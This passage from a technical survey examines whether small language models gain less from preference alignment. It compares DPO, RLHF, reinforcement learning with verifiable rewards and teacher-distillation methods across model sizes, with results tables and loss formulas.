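These results are from 2023, and they only partly concern preferences, because the Llama 2 chat models had gone through RLHF but the fine-tuned versions of Llama 1 and Falcon had only gone through SFT on conversations. The smallest models had 7 billion parameters, so the experiments are weak evidence about models a tenth of that size. GPT-4 was also an imperfect judge. It agreed with human annotators in 61% of cases on whether an answer contained any factual error, although Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

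### Changing the starting point at a fixed size

A more direct approach is to change a model's abilities before training without changing its size. The clearest experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so they reward correct answers rather than preferred ones.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested a case similar to the invented one above. They rewarded models only for producing one film quotation. For some runs, they first "seeded" the model, using SFT to make the quotation more likely. The table shows the percentage of the time each model produced it.

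| Model | Unseeded, before | Unseeded, after | Seeded, before | Seeded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

Without seeding, Qwen2-7B gained 96 points and Qwen2-1.5B gained less than half a point. Capacity alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2-1.5B gained 85 points when seeding let it start at 8%, and the largest model in the table learned nothing without seeding. Size may still have played some part, since Qwen2-7B ended slightly higher than the seeded Qwen2-1.5B despite starting lower.

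The starting point mattered much less when the reward gave partial credit. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised that rate to 10.2%, while also rewarding correct intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. With partial credit for near matches, the unseeded Qwen3-1.7B also reached nearly 50% on the quotation.

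Preference training probably falls somewhere between these cases. A reward model scores every response, so a slightly better answer can earn slightly more, but one score for a whole response is much less informative than a mark for each step. Training also depends on the scores differing between responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found, in experiments that included Pythia-1B, that training raised the reward more when the reward model's scores varied more across the starting model's responses. Those experiments changed only the reward model, not the base model, but a weak model whose answers are all about equally bad would presumably get similar scores from any reward model.

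*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguished between knowing the parts of a skill and being able to combine them. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Qu then showed some copies of each model 100 or 300 worked examples of chaining the operations. All the copies could carry out each operation almost perfectly before reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for solving problems that chained two to four operations. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved before and after reinforcement learning.

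| Chains seen beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 54.8 → 97.9 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 |

The gains rise and then fall with the starting level, much as they do in the invented case. The largest gain, 68 points, came from a start of 19.2%. A start of 96.0% left little room to improve, and the gain was only 3 points. Gemma, the smallest of the three models, improved even though it started at zero. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough for it to improve.

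Both experiments use artificial tasks. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two ordinary base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, for example $(30-25+3)\times 4=32$. Both models started with similarly low accuracy and went through identical reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

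Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to habits in the models' written reasoning. Qwen more often checked its results, abandoned approaches that were failing, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target. They then gave Llama these habits in two ways:

- **Worked examples.** They fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that showed the habits. After reinforcement learning it matched or exceeded Qwen, even when every solution in the examples was wrong. Examples padded with meaningless text to the same length left it at about 30–35%.
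- **More pretraining.** They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that contained the habits, and it again performed about as well as Qwen. The same amount of mathematical text without them helped little.

This is the best evidence that models of the same size can differ in how much they gain, because training on extra text removed the difference without adding parameters. The amount of extra text was tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in ordinary pretraining. Accuracy before training would not have revealed the missing ability, since the two models started at about the same level. Size may also help, as Llama-3.1-70B showed more of these habits than Llama-3.2-3B, although it also rarely abandoned a failing approach.

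It is unclear how much of this applies to preference alignment. Checking arithmetic helps a model play a number game but may do little to help it write a letter of condolence. Gandhi and colleagues expect the principle to hold in other fields, with different habits mattering in each.

### When more pretraining makes later training harder

More pretraining can make a small model worse after fine-tuning, which suggests that a weak base model is not the whole problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same data. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic's dialogue data, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token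 version, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

The dialogue data came from a preference dataset, but Springer and colleagues used it for instruction tuning, not preference optimisation. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a shared learning rate that suited some checkpoints poorly does not explain the drop.

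Researchers have proposed that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change. To test this, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Past a certain point, the extra damage outweighs the gains from additional pretraining. Smaller updates reduce the damage, but they also limit what the model can learn.

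Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. One possible reason is that these models had seen less data per parameter. At 3 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model has seen about 430 tokens per parameter, while a 1-billion-parameter model has seen about 3,000. The experiments do not establish that this ratio decides when the problem begins. If it does, the small models in a family trained on the same data would reach that point first. They might then gain less from alignment because they had trained on so much data for their size, not because they lacked ability.

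Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied how easily later training undoes alignment. They used SFT to teach models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, then fine-tuned them on a smaller number of negative or unsafe examples. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the new behaviour faded faster in the larger ones. It also faded faster with more pretraining, in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a model with about 1 billion parameters, at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining uses far more text than alignment does, so further training tends to pull a model back towards what it learned during pretraining.

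The TinyLlama result is consistent with the claim by Springer and colleagues that more pretraining can make later training less effective. The Qwen result runs counter to the usual claim about small models, because the smallest model kept its new behaviour best. But Ji and colleagues did not use preference pairs. They also measured how long a change lasts rather than how much a model gains from it, so a large model could still gain more from alignment even if it loses those gains faster.

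## The view that the training signal is too coarse, and teaching by a larger model

Suppose a rejected answer about treating a fever gives four sentences of sound advice and then the wrong dose. The label records only that the other answer was better. DPO lowers the log-probability of the whole rejected answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it penalizes the sound advice with the same weight as the wrong dose. Over many pairs, the penalties on sound advice partly cancel out, because such advice also appears in chosen answers. But each update is noisy, and in public datasets it often concerns text that a small model would hardly ever write.

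On this view, small models can learn preferences, but the training signal is too coarse to teach them well. A larger model that has already been aligned could provide a finer signal by scoring each token. Gao and colleagues built two training methods on this idea. They say that giving one reward per response makes optimisation harder for small models in particular, but they do not explain why size should matter. One possible reason is that larger models already represent where an answer goes wrong, so they can learn more from a single reward.

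This explanation holds only if a finer signal helps small models more than it helps large ones. Otherwise, the coarse signal cannot account for the difference in gains from preference alignment.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Both methods need two versions of the teacher. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher and the student on the same 10,000 instruction examples, then trained a copy of the teacher with DPO on the preference pairs to make the "DPO teacher". The version without DPO is the "reference teacher". The teacher was Mistral-7B for the two Danube models, LLaMA-3.1-8B for LLaMA-3.2-1B, and LLaMA-2-13B for LLaMA-2-7B.

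The simpler method, dual-constrained knowledge distillation, uses only the DPO teacher. At every position in a response, the teacher and the student each assign a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DCKD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\alpha\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{w}+\mathcal{L}_{l}\big),\qquad
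\mathcal{L}_{w}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t-1$ tokens of the chosen response, $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ is the DPO teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. $\mathcal{L}_l$ is the same sum over the rejected response. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the teacher's part.

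Rejected responses can still be useful for training because the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token rather than to reproduce the token in the response. DPO has made the teacher less likely to continue in the same bad way. To save memory, the researchers stored only the teacher's 50 highest probabilities at each position.

### Rewarding each token

The second method, advantage-guided distillation, uses the change that DPO made in the teacher. For a possible next token $a$, the "advantage" is

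$$A(s_t,a)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}(a\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the reference teacher. The advantage is positive if DPO made the token more likely and negative if DPO made it less likely. Unlike in emulated fine-tuning, the log-ratio here serves as a training signal, so the student can run without the teacher afterwards.

The student first writes its own response $\hat y$ to each prompt. Training then minimises

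$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPA}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat y|}\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}(a\mid s_t)}\Big]$$

with $s_t$ now taken from the student's own response. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the signal and absorbs $\beta$. The inner sum runs over all candidate tokens, including the ones the student did not write.

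In an invented example, a user asks about taking ibuprofen every day, and the student has written "Long-term use is". To keep the arithmetic short, only three words are possible at the next position.

| Next word | Student | Teacher before DPO | Teacher after DPO | Log-ratio | Push on the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| risky | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.69 | +0.19 |
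| common | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.06 |

The inner sum is the average log-ratio under the student's probabilities:

$$0.60\times(-0.69)+0.20\times 0.69+0.20\times 0=-0.28$$

The push on a word is the student's probability for it times the difference between its log-ratio and this average. For "safe" that is $0.60\times(-0.69+0.28)=-0.25$. DPO left the teacher's probability for "common" unchanged, but the word still gets a small push upwards because its log-ratio of 0 is above the average of $-0.28$.

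Dual-constrained distillation would push the student in the same direction here, but it would stop once the student matched the teacher at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The advantage-guided signal would keep pushing until the student always wrote "risky", limited only by the SFT term and the length of training. With Danube2-1.8B, Gao and colleagues found that a $\gamma$ above 3 lowered the scores from a separate reward model, a case of overoptimisation.

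Their combined method runs dual-constrained distillation first, lets the improved student write new responses, and then applies advantage-guided distillation to those.

### Results by model size

The table gives MT-Bench scores after training on DPO-MIX-7K. The starting score is the student's score before it had seen any preference data.

| Student | Start | DPO | Dual-constrained | Advantage-guided | Combined | Teacher |
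|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | 2.54 | 2.52 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 5.64 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 3.29 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.02 | 6.26 |
| Danube2-1.8B | 3.80 | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.40 | 5.64 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.26 | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.53 | 5.08 | 5.65 |

The combined method beat DPO for every student. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, the share of the distance to the teacher that it closed, measured from the "SFT" score of 3.34, is

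$$\frac{4.02-3.34}{6.26-3.34}=\frac{0.68}{2.92}\approx 23\%$$

against 2% for DPO. Starting from 3.29 instead makes little difference, at 25% and 4%. On HelpSteer2, the student reached 3.99 with the combined method and 3.38 with DPO.

But the finer signal helped the smallest student least. The combined method raised the 500-million-parameter model's score by 0.21, the 1-billion model's by 0.73, the 1.8-billion model's by 0.60 and the 7-billion model's by 0.82. Those gains closed 7%, 25%, 33% and 59% of the gap to each model's teacher. On HelpSteer2 the smallest model again gained least, 0.22 against 0.53 to 0.70 for the others. The comparison is rough, because the teachers differ and LLaMA-2-7B's teacher was less than twice its size. Still, if a coarse signal were the main thing limiting the 500-million-parameter model, marking every token should have helped it more.

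The effect on fixed benchmarks was small. The combined method raised LLaMA-3.2-1B's average score on the six tests from 42.0 to 43.0. Its TruthfulQA score rose by five points, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 6.8% to 5.2%. Gao and colleagues tried six values each of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for their own methods and describe no such search for DPO, so part of the advantage over DPO may come from better settings.

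### What the teacher contributes

Gao and colleagues removed parts of each method to see what mattered. The scores are again from MT-Bench.

| Version | Danube3-500M | Danube2-1.8B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.54 | 3.80 | 4.26 |
| Dual-constrained, full | 2.67 | 4.09 | 4.96 |
| Teacher trained with SFT instead of DPO | 2.46 | 3.63 | 4.60 |
| No matching on rejected responses | 2.60 | 4.04 | 4.68 |
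| Advantage-guided, full | 2.56 | 4.12 | 4.53 |
| No reference teacher | 2.43 | 3.78 | 4.45 |

A teacher trained with SFT on the chosen responses gives the student a full set of probabilities at every position, just as a teacher trained with DPO does. Yet with the SFT teacher, both Danube students ended below their starting scores. A detailed signal is therefore not enough, and the teacher must also have learned the preferences. Removing the reference teacher did similar damage. Without it, the student imitates everything the DPO teacher does instead of only what DPO changed.

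Another experiment varied the text that the advantage-guided signal marks. With Danube2-1.8B as the student, the researchers replaced the student's own responses with text from three other sources and measured AlpacaEval win rates against the standard version. The version using the dataset's preferred responses won only 30.6% of comparisons, and the one using the teacher's responses won 30.5%. Gao and colleagues conclude that training should use the kind of text the student will write later. However, the version using the dataset's rejected responses won 49.1%, almost matching the standard version, although the student didn't write those responses either. Perhaps the text mainly needs to contain mistakes for the teacher to mark, which good responses mostly lack.

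### Is it the coarseness?

The most direct test of the view delivers the same advantage to a student in three ways:

- **One reward per response.** The student receives the sum of the advantages of all its tokens, at the end.
- **One reward per token.** The student receives the advantage of each token it wrote.
- **All candidate tokens.** At each position, the student sees the advantages of the tokens it could have written, as in advantage-guided distillation.

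The student trained with one reward per response won 27.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons against the advantage-guided student, and the student trained with one reward per token won 40.0%. Both used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same two teachers, so the difference is good evidence that a finer reward helps. The advantage-guided student's lead over the per-token student is harder to interpret, because advantage-guided distillation also replaces reinforcement learning with training on fixed responses. Gao and colleagues ran no such comparison with a large student, which might have benefited just as much.

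They also make a theoretical argument about sample complexity, the number of samples a learner needs to find the best next token. A learner that is given the advantages of all tokens can look up the highest. One that gets a reward per token has to try every token in the vocabulary, and one that gets a single reward per response has to try every possible way of finishing the response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and ten left to write, that is about $10^{45}$ continuations.

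This argument proves less than the numbers suggest. RLHF works with one reward per response and nobody tries $10^{45}$ continuations, since a model generalises from the few it does try. More importantly, the lookup finds the best token only if the teacher's advantage is correct. The formula comes from a result about the ideal model for a given reward:

$$Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}(a\mid s)}$$

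$\pi^*$ is the model that maximises total reward minus the drift penalty. $Q^*$ is the expected value of that total under $\pi^*$ after it writes token $a$, and $V^*$ is the expected value before it chooses a token. Gao and colleagues use the DPO teacher in place of $\pi^*$. This substitution is exact only if DPO training produced $\pi^*$, which is doubtful given the earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects wrongly ranked pairs.

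Even a perfect teacher could favor tokens that don't suit a small student, because $Q^*$ measures how good a token is if the ideal model writes the rest of the response. For example, a large model may do well to begin a proof with a clever substitution, but a small model that copies this step may be unable to finish the proof, and would have done better with a plainer opening.

The lookup also takes little compute only because the teacher has already been trained, and it was trained on the same 7,000 or so pairs with one verdict each. So the pairs did contain usable information about preferences. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters could extract enough of it from coarse labels to teach others, which the small students apparently could not do. This fits the view that small models need a finer training signal and the claim that they represent fine differences less well equally well.

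### Reweighting pairs without a teacher

One of the rival methods in the same study needs no teacher at all. *WPO* (2024) presents weighted preference optimisation, which keeps the DPO loss and gives each pair a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,u(y_w)-\beta\,u(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $w$ of a response is higher when the current model is more likely to write it, and a pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. A pair with response weights of 0.5 and 0.4 therefore counts for 0.20, while one with 0.2 and 0.1 counts for 0.02. This concentrates training on text that resembles the model's own, which approximates training on pairs the model wrote itself.

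With this change, LLaMA-3.2-1B reached 3.68 on MT-Bench after training on DPO-MIX-7K, 0.34 above its "SFT" score. Gao and colleagues report the same gain for DPO on Mistral-7B. On HelpSteer2, the reweighted model won 48.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the advantage-guided student, compared with 39.3% for DPO. The reweighted model also did better than dual-constrained distillation on both measures and both datasets.

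WPO still uses one verdict per pair, so its success suggests that much of the trouble with ordinary DPO at this size came from training on other models' text, which a developer can address without a larger model. The evidence is thin, though, because Gao and colleagues report WPO for only one of their four students, and Mistral-7B might also have gained more from WPO than from DPO. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that WPO consistently improved on DPO, even though its weights do not properly correct for the mismatch between the data and the model.

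Sequence-level distillation, which fine-tunes the student on responses the teacher wrote, was also competitive. On DPO-MIX-7K, it gave LLaMA-3.2-1B a higher MT-Bench score than dual-constrained distillation (3.74 against 3.50) but a lower AlpacaEval win rate (29.7% against 37.5%). On HelpSteer2, the two methods tied on MT-Bench, and sequence-level distillation had the higher win rate. For this student, training on the teacher's full probabilities had no clear benefit over training on its finished answers. The advantage-guided method did better than both methods.

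### A finer verdict or a better judge

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, also start from the belief that small models have trouble with subtle preferences. Their method, preference-aligned distillation, gives a training signal finer than one judgment per pair but coarser than a score for every token.

1. The student writes four responses to a prompt.
2. The teacher scores each response. Part of the score is the average log-probability that the teacher gives to its tokens. The rest comes from a multiple-choice question in which the teacher picks the best of the four.
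3. The scores become probabilities for all 24 possible rankings of the four responses. A narrow lead gives the reverse order a fair chance, and a wide lead makes it very unlikely.
4. Training moves the student's own probabilities for the 24 rankings towards the teacher's.

A simpler version uses only the most likely ranking. The table compares these with two other ways of learning from a teacher. It shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in per cent, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. All the students had already been instruction-tuned.

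| Training | Gemma-2-2B, taught by Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-3B, taught by Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B, taught by Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Matching token probabilities | 41.7 | 29.1 | – |
| DPO | 43.8 | 31.4 | 49.4 |
| Single most likely ranking | 46.1 | 32.7 | 50.5 |
| Probabilities for all rankings | 49.6 | 33.6 | 52.0 |

Across the last three rows, a finer preference signal helped by 2 to 6 points in total. But matching token probabilities, the most detailed signal in the table, gave the smallest gains. The choice of teacher mattered far more than the method. Llama-3.2-3B scored about 18 points higher with Gemma-2-9B as its teacher than with Llama-3.1-8B, under both DPO and the full method.

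With the better teacher, plain DPO raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model by more than 21 points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models cannot learn much from one verdict per pair. However, the student may just have learned a style of answer that Gemma uses and the judge rates highly.

When Gu and colleagues scored responses by the teacher's log-probabilities alone, Gemma-2-2B gained only about 2 points instead of 10. A model gives high probability to common phrasing as well as to good answers, so they added the multiple-choice question. Unlike dual-constrained distillation, which has no protection against this problem, advantage-guided distillation has some, because a phrase that is merely common is common both before and after DPO and cancels out of the ratio.

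### On-policy distillation in current practice

Developers of small models now rely heavily on larger models as teachers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-stage training process for the largest models, including reinforcement learning with rewards for human preferences. Six smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, did not go through most of this process and learned from the large ones in two phases. They were first trained to imitate answers the teachers had written. Then they wrote their own answers, and training moved their token probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that also process images.

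The second phase is on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades every token the student writes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess. A novice who only watches a grandmaster sees excellent moves in positions the novice will rarely reach. It is more useful to have a strong player grade each of the novice's own moves.

The Qwen team compared this phase with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used only mathematics and code. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Scores are percentages.

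| Training after the first phase | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation was clearly better and used a tenth of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. This doesn't prove that small models need a teacher to learn preferences, though people sometimes cite it as proof, because the comparison covers only one model, which is larger than those usually called small, and neither benchmark measures what people prefer.

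It also shows why the success of distillation is weak evidence about what causes small gains from DPO. The team measured the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share at 90.0%, while distillation raised it to 93.3%. The teacher apparently helped the student find some solutions it had not found before. Distillation thus provides new ability as well as a finer signal, so a student that improves may have lacked either one.

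Good teaching also did not make models of different sizes perform equally well. After the same two phases, with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.1% on Arena-Hard and Qwen3-0.6B scored 8.5%. These are final scores rather than gains, so the gap may partly reflect the smaller model's weaker pretraining.

Some evidence comes from genuinely small students, again on tasks with checkable answers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compared a variant of on-policy distillation with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The variant raised Qwen3-1.7B's AIME 2024 score from 10% to above 41% within 150 updates. GRPO reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. Ordinary on-policy distillation was less dependable. When it was used to train Qwen3-0.6B on a logic puzzle, the student improved at first, collapsed halfway through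 training and never caught up with the teacher, whereas a student trained with the variant overtook the teacher.

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, propose a rule that matches these results: a single reward per response is most useful for models that can discover better answers by exploring, and token-by-token teaching is better for passing what those models learned to a smaller one. This is a more careful version of the coarse-signal view because it attributes the difference to the ability to explore.

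Separating the effect of the finer signal from that of the teacher's extra ability requires a teacher that is no better than the student. SIA-Lab, run jointly by Tsinghua University and ByteDance, tried this in mathematics. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, then used the difference between the model before and after training as the signal for a 7-billion-parameter student, much like the advantage in Gao and colleagues' method. The student initially scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, while the small model scored 51.3% after its training. Imitating the small model directly lowered the student's score to about 50%, but learning from the difference raised it. A token-by-token signal can therefore help even when the teacher is weaker than the student. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses a similar difference to teach smaller models from a larger one, with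 a 30-billion-parameter teacher and Qwen3 students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

### Which model should write the rejected responses

Developers without access to a teacher's probabilities can still use its answers. They often run DPO with the teacher's response as chosen and the student's own response as rejected. This seems sensible, since the student needs to unlearn its own mistakes.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues found in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (October 2026) that mistakes from smaller models work better as rejected responses. They first trained Qwen2.5 students to imitate correct programs by GPT-4o, then ran DPO on 24,248 further problems. Each pair used a correct GPT-4o program as the chosen response and a program that failed at least one test as the rejected one. For a given student, only the source of the failed programs varied. The table gives the percentage of correct programs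 on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four attempts. The "chosen only" column comes from further SFT on the chosen programs, without DPO.

| Student | Before DPO | Chosen only | Own failures | Best smaller model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

The "own failures" here come from the original model, before it imitated GPT-4o. Failures written after that stage worked even less well, at 52.7% for the 7-billion-parameter student. All 18 combinations of a student with a smaller Qwen model worked better than either kind of own failure, and the smaller models also cost less to run.

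When the rejected responses were the students' own failures, DPO showed the familiar pattern of helping small models less. Compared with training on the chosen programs only, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score by 1.7 points and raised the 72-billion-parameter student's by 0.9, with the other two in between. When the failures came from the best smaller model, the four students gained 2.2, 1.7, 1.0 and 2.5 points, with no trend by size. In this experiment, then, the smaller students did worse with their own failures because of what those responses contained.

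Cai and colleagues explain this by how close a student's failures are to correct answers. If a task asks for the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest number differs from a correct one in the part that matters. A program that finds the largest number but never returns less than zero is almost right, and DPO penalizes the correct part along with the error. To test this explanation, they took eight failed programs per problem from one small model and chose either those to which the 14-billion-parameter student assigned a low probability or those to which it assigned a high one. The student got 63.1% correct with the low-probability programs and 61.9% with the high-probability ones.

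When the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter student failed programs from other problems, it reached 58.6%, about the same as with failed programs from the same problem. With random text of the same length instead, it reached 57.4%. The student seems to have learned rather little through DPO here from the specific mistake in each pair.

These results appear to conflict with the success of WPO, which gives more weight to responses that the model is likely to write, and of advantage-guided distillation, which used the student's own text. However, the methods differ in how they treat a near miss. A teacher that scores every token can penalise only the line that fails, so the student's own text is good training material. DPO applies one preference label to the whole program, so penalising a failed program also penalises its correct lines. This does less harm when the failed program has little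 in common with the right answer. That would support the view that the signal is too coarse when DPO trains on a model's own mistakes. It does not explain why WPO worked, although WPO also weights the chosen response, and the public pairs it used probably contained few near misses.

The study's programming problems and a parallel experiment in mathematics have answers that a computer can check. With human preferences, a weaker model's response is not always the worse one, so someone would have to verify the labels. The smallest student in the study has 7 billion parameters, and a student with 500 million would have few smaller models to learn from.

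## The view that small models gain as much or more

There is also good reason to expect preference alignment to produce large gains in small models. They usually have more headroom, which is the distance from a model's starting score to the best possible score from a reward model or on a benchmark. A weak model's responses have more faults for training to correct, while a strong model already writes many of the responses that people prefer.

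### InstructGPT

The best-known result on this side comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's first family of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors wrote example responses for SFT and ranked the models' responses for RLHF. In the final evaluation, they preferred the aligned 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions.

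So training can matter more to users than a hundredfold difference in size. But this is weak evidence about the gain from preference alignment. The original GPT-3 was a base model, so the small model's advantage includes what it learned from SFT as well as from RLHF. The comparison also leaves out the large model's gain from the same training. The contractors preferred the aligned 175-billion-parameter model to the original in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred RLHF models to SFT models, but Ouyang and colleagues only chart the win rates by size and do not state how much each size gained from RLHF.

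They do give benchmark scores for every size and stage. The table shows the change from the SFT model to the model after plain RLHF, on scales from 0 to 100. Every prompt included a few solved examples.

| Test | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, share of answers both true and informative | +25.7 | +32.1 | +48.1 |
| SST, positive or negative sentiment | −11.5 | −5.3 | +0.8 |
| SQuAD 2, questions about a passage | +1.5 | −1.6 | −14.0 |
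| QuAC, a series of questions about a passage | −4.1 | −2.5 | −12.8 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | −2.2 | −3.9 | −8.1 |
| Translation from French | −3.1 | −1.8 | −8.5 |

The first two rows show the usual advantage for large models. On the other four tests the largest model lost the most, the reverse of the pattern Bai and colleagues found for the alignment tax in the same year. Tuning may explain some of this, since the researchers could try only two learning rates at 175 billion parameters but tried a wider range for the smaller models. They recovered most of the losses by mixing pretraining text into RLHF, and they call the models trained this way InstructGPT.

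The TruthfulQA result also depends on the prompt. When the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, plain RLHF raised the smallest model's score by 50 points and the other two models' scores by 38 each. The largest model had become so cautious that many of its answers were true but uninformative.

### Policies of different sizes, one reward model

The headroom argument has a counterpart in the mathematics of RLHF. Take the ideal model $\pi_r$ from the formula behind DPO and weaken the drift penalty slightly, which means increasing $1/\beta$. The model's average reward on a prompt then rises at the rate

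$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_r}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the rewards across the model's own responses. If good responses earn 1, bad ones earn 0 and a share $p$ of the responses is good, the variance is $p(1-p)$. That comes to 0.25 when half of the responses are good, and to about 0.01 when either 1% or 99% are.

For a small change in the penalty, the headroom argument therefore holds only when more than half of the responses are already good. When fewer than half are good, the weaker of two models gains less. With stronger training, the largest gain shifts to a weaker model, which in the earlier example starts with 18% good responses.

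In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of model size while keeping the reward model and training method the same. They trained policies, the models that learn from the rewards, with 9 billion, about 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters. The reward model had learned from preference pairs for chat and from right-or-wrong labels for tasks such as mathematics and code. The researchers averaged the change in score over three tests: MATH (competition problems), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

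With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain fell steadily from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. Larger policies also gained less with a 200-billion-parameter reward model. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling and suspect that errors in the reward model cause it. A stronger policy may be right more often where the reward model is wrong, so following the rewards helps it less.

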